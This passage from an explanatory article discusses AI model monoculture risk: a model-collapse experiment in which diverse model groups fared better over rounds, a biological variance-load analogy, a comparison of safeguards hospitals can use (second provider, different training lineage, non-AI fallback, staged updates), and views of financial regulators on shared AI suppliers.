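A single model had the best average over the first two or three rounds but then got rapidly worse. The group of 16 started badly, since each member had only a sixteenth of the data, but improved over time. Over all ten rounds, four models gave the best average in both families. So diversity helped only up to a point, and the best number of models rose with the number of rounds.

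The best number of models also rose with their size. With models almost three times as large, the best number over ten rounds was 16, the largest number tested, so the true optimum may be higher. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with original text in each round improved performance but made little difference to the best number of models.

Hodel and West's explanation is that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, while another model's output may contain something the first model has lost. Dividing the data also limits how much bad text each model trains on in later rounds. The experiment doesn't fully separate these effects, although follow-up tests suggest that the amount of data alone can't explain the results.

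The early disadvantage of diversity disappeared in three smaller experiments. One combined two families of model instead of dividing the data, another used a second model that brought in new data, and the third tested each model on the kind of text it was meant for. For hospitals, this suggests that diversity is less of a disadvantage if each model learns from records the others don't have or serves a different kind of patient.

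These results concern slow decline, not a sudden shift, and the models were tiny by current standards. The researchers also averaged the models' separate scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well a group's combined answers would score. It does show that a comparison straight after training can favour a single model that will do worse later.

Biologists know a similar trade-off. Even when a population's average trait is ideal for its environment, individuals that differ from the average do less well. The resulting loss of average fitness is called variance load. The earlier equation for a moving ideal already includes it. For a population whose average is exactly right, the equation reduces to

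W = W_max · √(ω²/V)

where V includes the heritable variance. In the earlier example, a perfectly adapted individual leaves 1.5 offspring, but the average individual leaves only 1.464. Doubling the heritable variance lowers this to 1.447, a loss of about 1%, and almost doubles the rate of change that the population can survive. That is a very good bargain.

In the same example, the fastest environmental change the population can survive peaks when the heritable variance is about 28 times its original value. At 49 times, the average individual can only just replace itself even if the environment never changes. Real populations are unlikely to be that variable, but the equation has the same general shape as Hodel and West's result, in which protection rises to an optimum and then falls.

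An organism has to live with its own traits, so variation lowers a biological population's average fitness in every generation. A hospital, however, can avoid most of the equivalent loss by storing an unusual model or running it without acting on its output.

### What each safeguard leaves shared

A hospital that wants some protection without running five models has several options. They differ mainly in what they diversify.

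| Safeguard | What it diversifies | What may stay shared |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Company, servers and update schedule | Training data, teacher models, even the foundation model |
| Different training lineage | Foundation model, teacher models and some of the data | Public internet text and popular benchmarks |
| Non-AI fallback | The whole method of deciding | Hard cases and gaps in medical knowledge |
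| Staged updates | Versions in use at the same time | Everything the old and new versions have in common |

A second provider is the simplest kind of diversity to arrange, and it protects well against an outage or a withdrawn product. It protects against a new disease only if its model fails on different patients than the first model does, which a different brand doesn't guarantee. The two apps for trauma survivors, for example, had different developers but the same underlying model.

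Choosing a spare model with a different training lineage deals with this more directly. A hospital would ask both suppliers which foundation model they started from, whose outputs they trained on and where their medical data came from. Suppliers may refuse to answer, or may not know. The hospital can then test both models on the same unusual cases and count how often the spare is right when the main model is wrong. These tests can't cover a disease that nobody has seen.

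A non-AI fallback, such as nurses with a written protocol, has the least in common with the models, but it isn't fully independent of them, since people also find some cases hard. In the dermatology comparison, the two doctors' errors overlapped even more than the two models' did. The fallback's main limit is capacity. At five minutes per patient, 300 arrivals a day require 25 hours of nurses' time.

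Staged updates protect against a different danger, a fault in the update itself. Suppose the five hospitals install each new version one at a time, a week apart. If staff notice a fault within a week, it affects one hospital instead of five. But if the update repairs a model that is failing everywhere, the other four hospitals keep the failing version for a combined ten extra weeks (1 + 2 + 3 + 4). Staging therefore suits routine updates better than emergency repairs. A hospital also needs a contract that lets it stay on the old version, an option that developers who had chosen the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not get.

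For most hospitals, the best starting point is probably a combination of one good model for everyday use, a backup of different lineage, and enough trained staff to manage for a few days without either model.

### What financial regulators have said

Financial authorities have been especially vocal about dependence on a few AI suppliers. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns in its foreword that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers", along with cyber threats, increases operational risk for firms and public authorities.

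The same review includes a special feature on AI, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the feature concluded that firms that share a technology also share risks, even if they use it for different purposes. For example, one bank might use a model for credit scoring and another for fraud detection. This concern is much the same as the component-sharing hypothesis.

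The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis, has focused more on cyberattacks. In August, its chair warned about the risks of frontier AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). Bailey asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026).

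A bank could meet Bailey's request with manual procedures and regular drills while still using the same model as its competitors. This would prepare it for a joint failure without making one less likely. That might be enough for an outage. It would help less if the shared model kept running but misjudged borrowers unnoticed after a change in the economy, because nobody would know to start the manual procedures.

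The FSB has also drawn up 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026) reported in June that the FSB was seeking comments on a draft for senior managers. The report followed in November, and Hodge (2026), in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*, describes the practices as ones that institutions should consider.

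Some academic critics want much stronger measures. Hedden and Raghavan quote a proposal to ban any one company, or its algorithm, from dominating hiring or lending across a whole sector. In triage, a limit on companies could force the five hospitals to buy from five different suppliers and still leave them with products built on the same foundation model.
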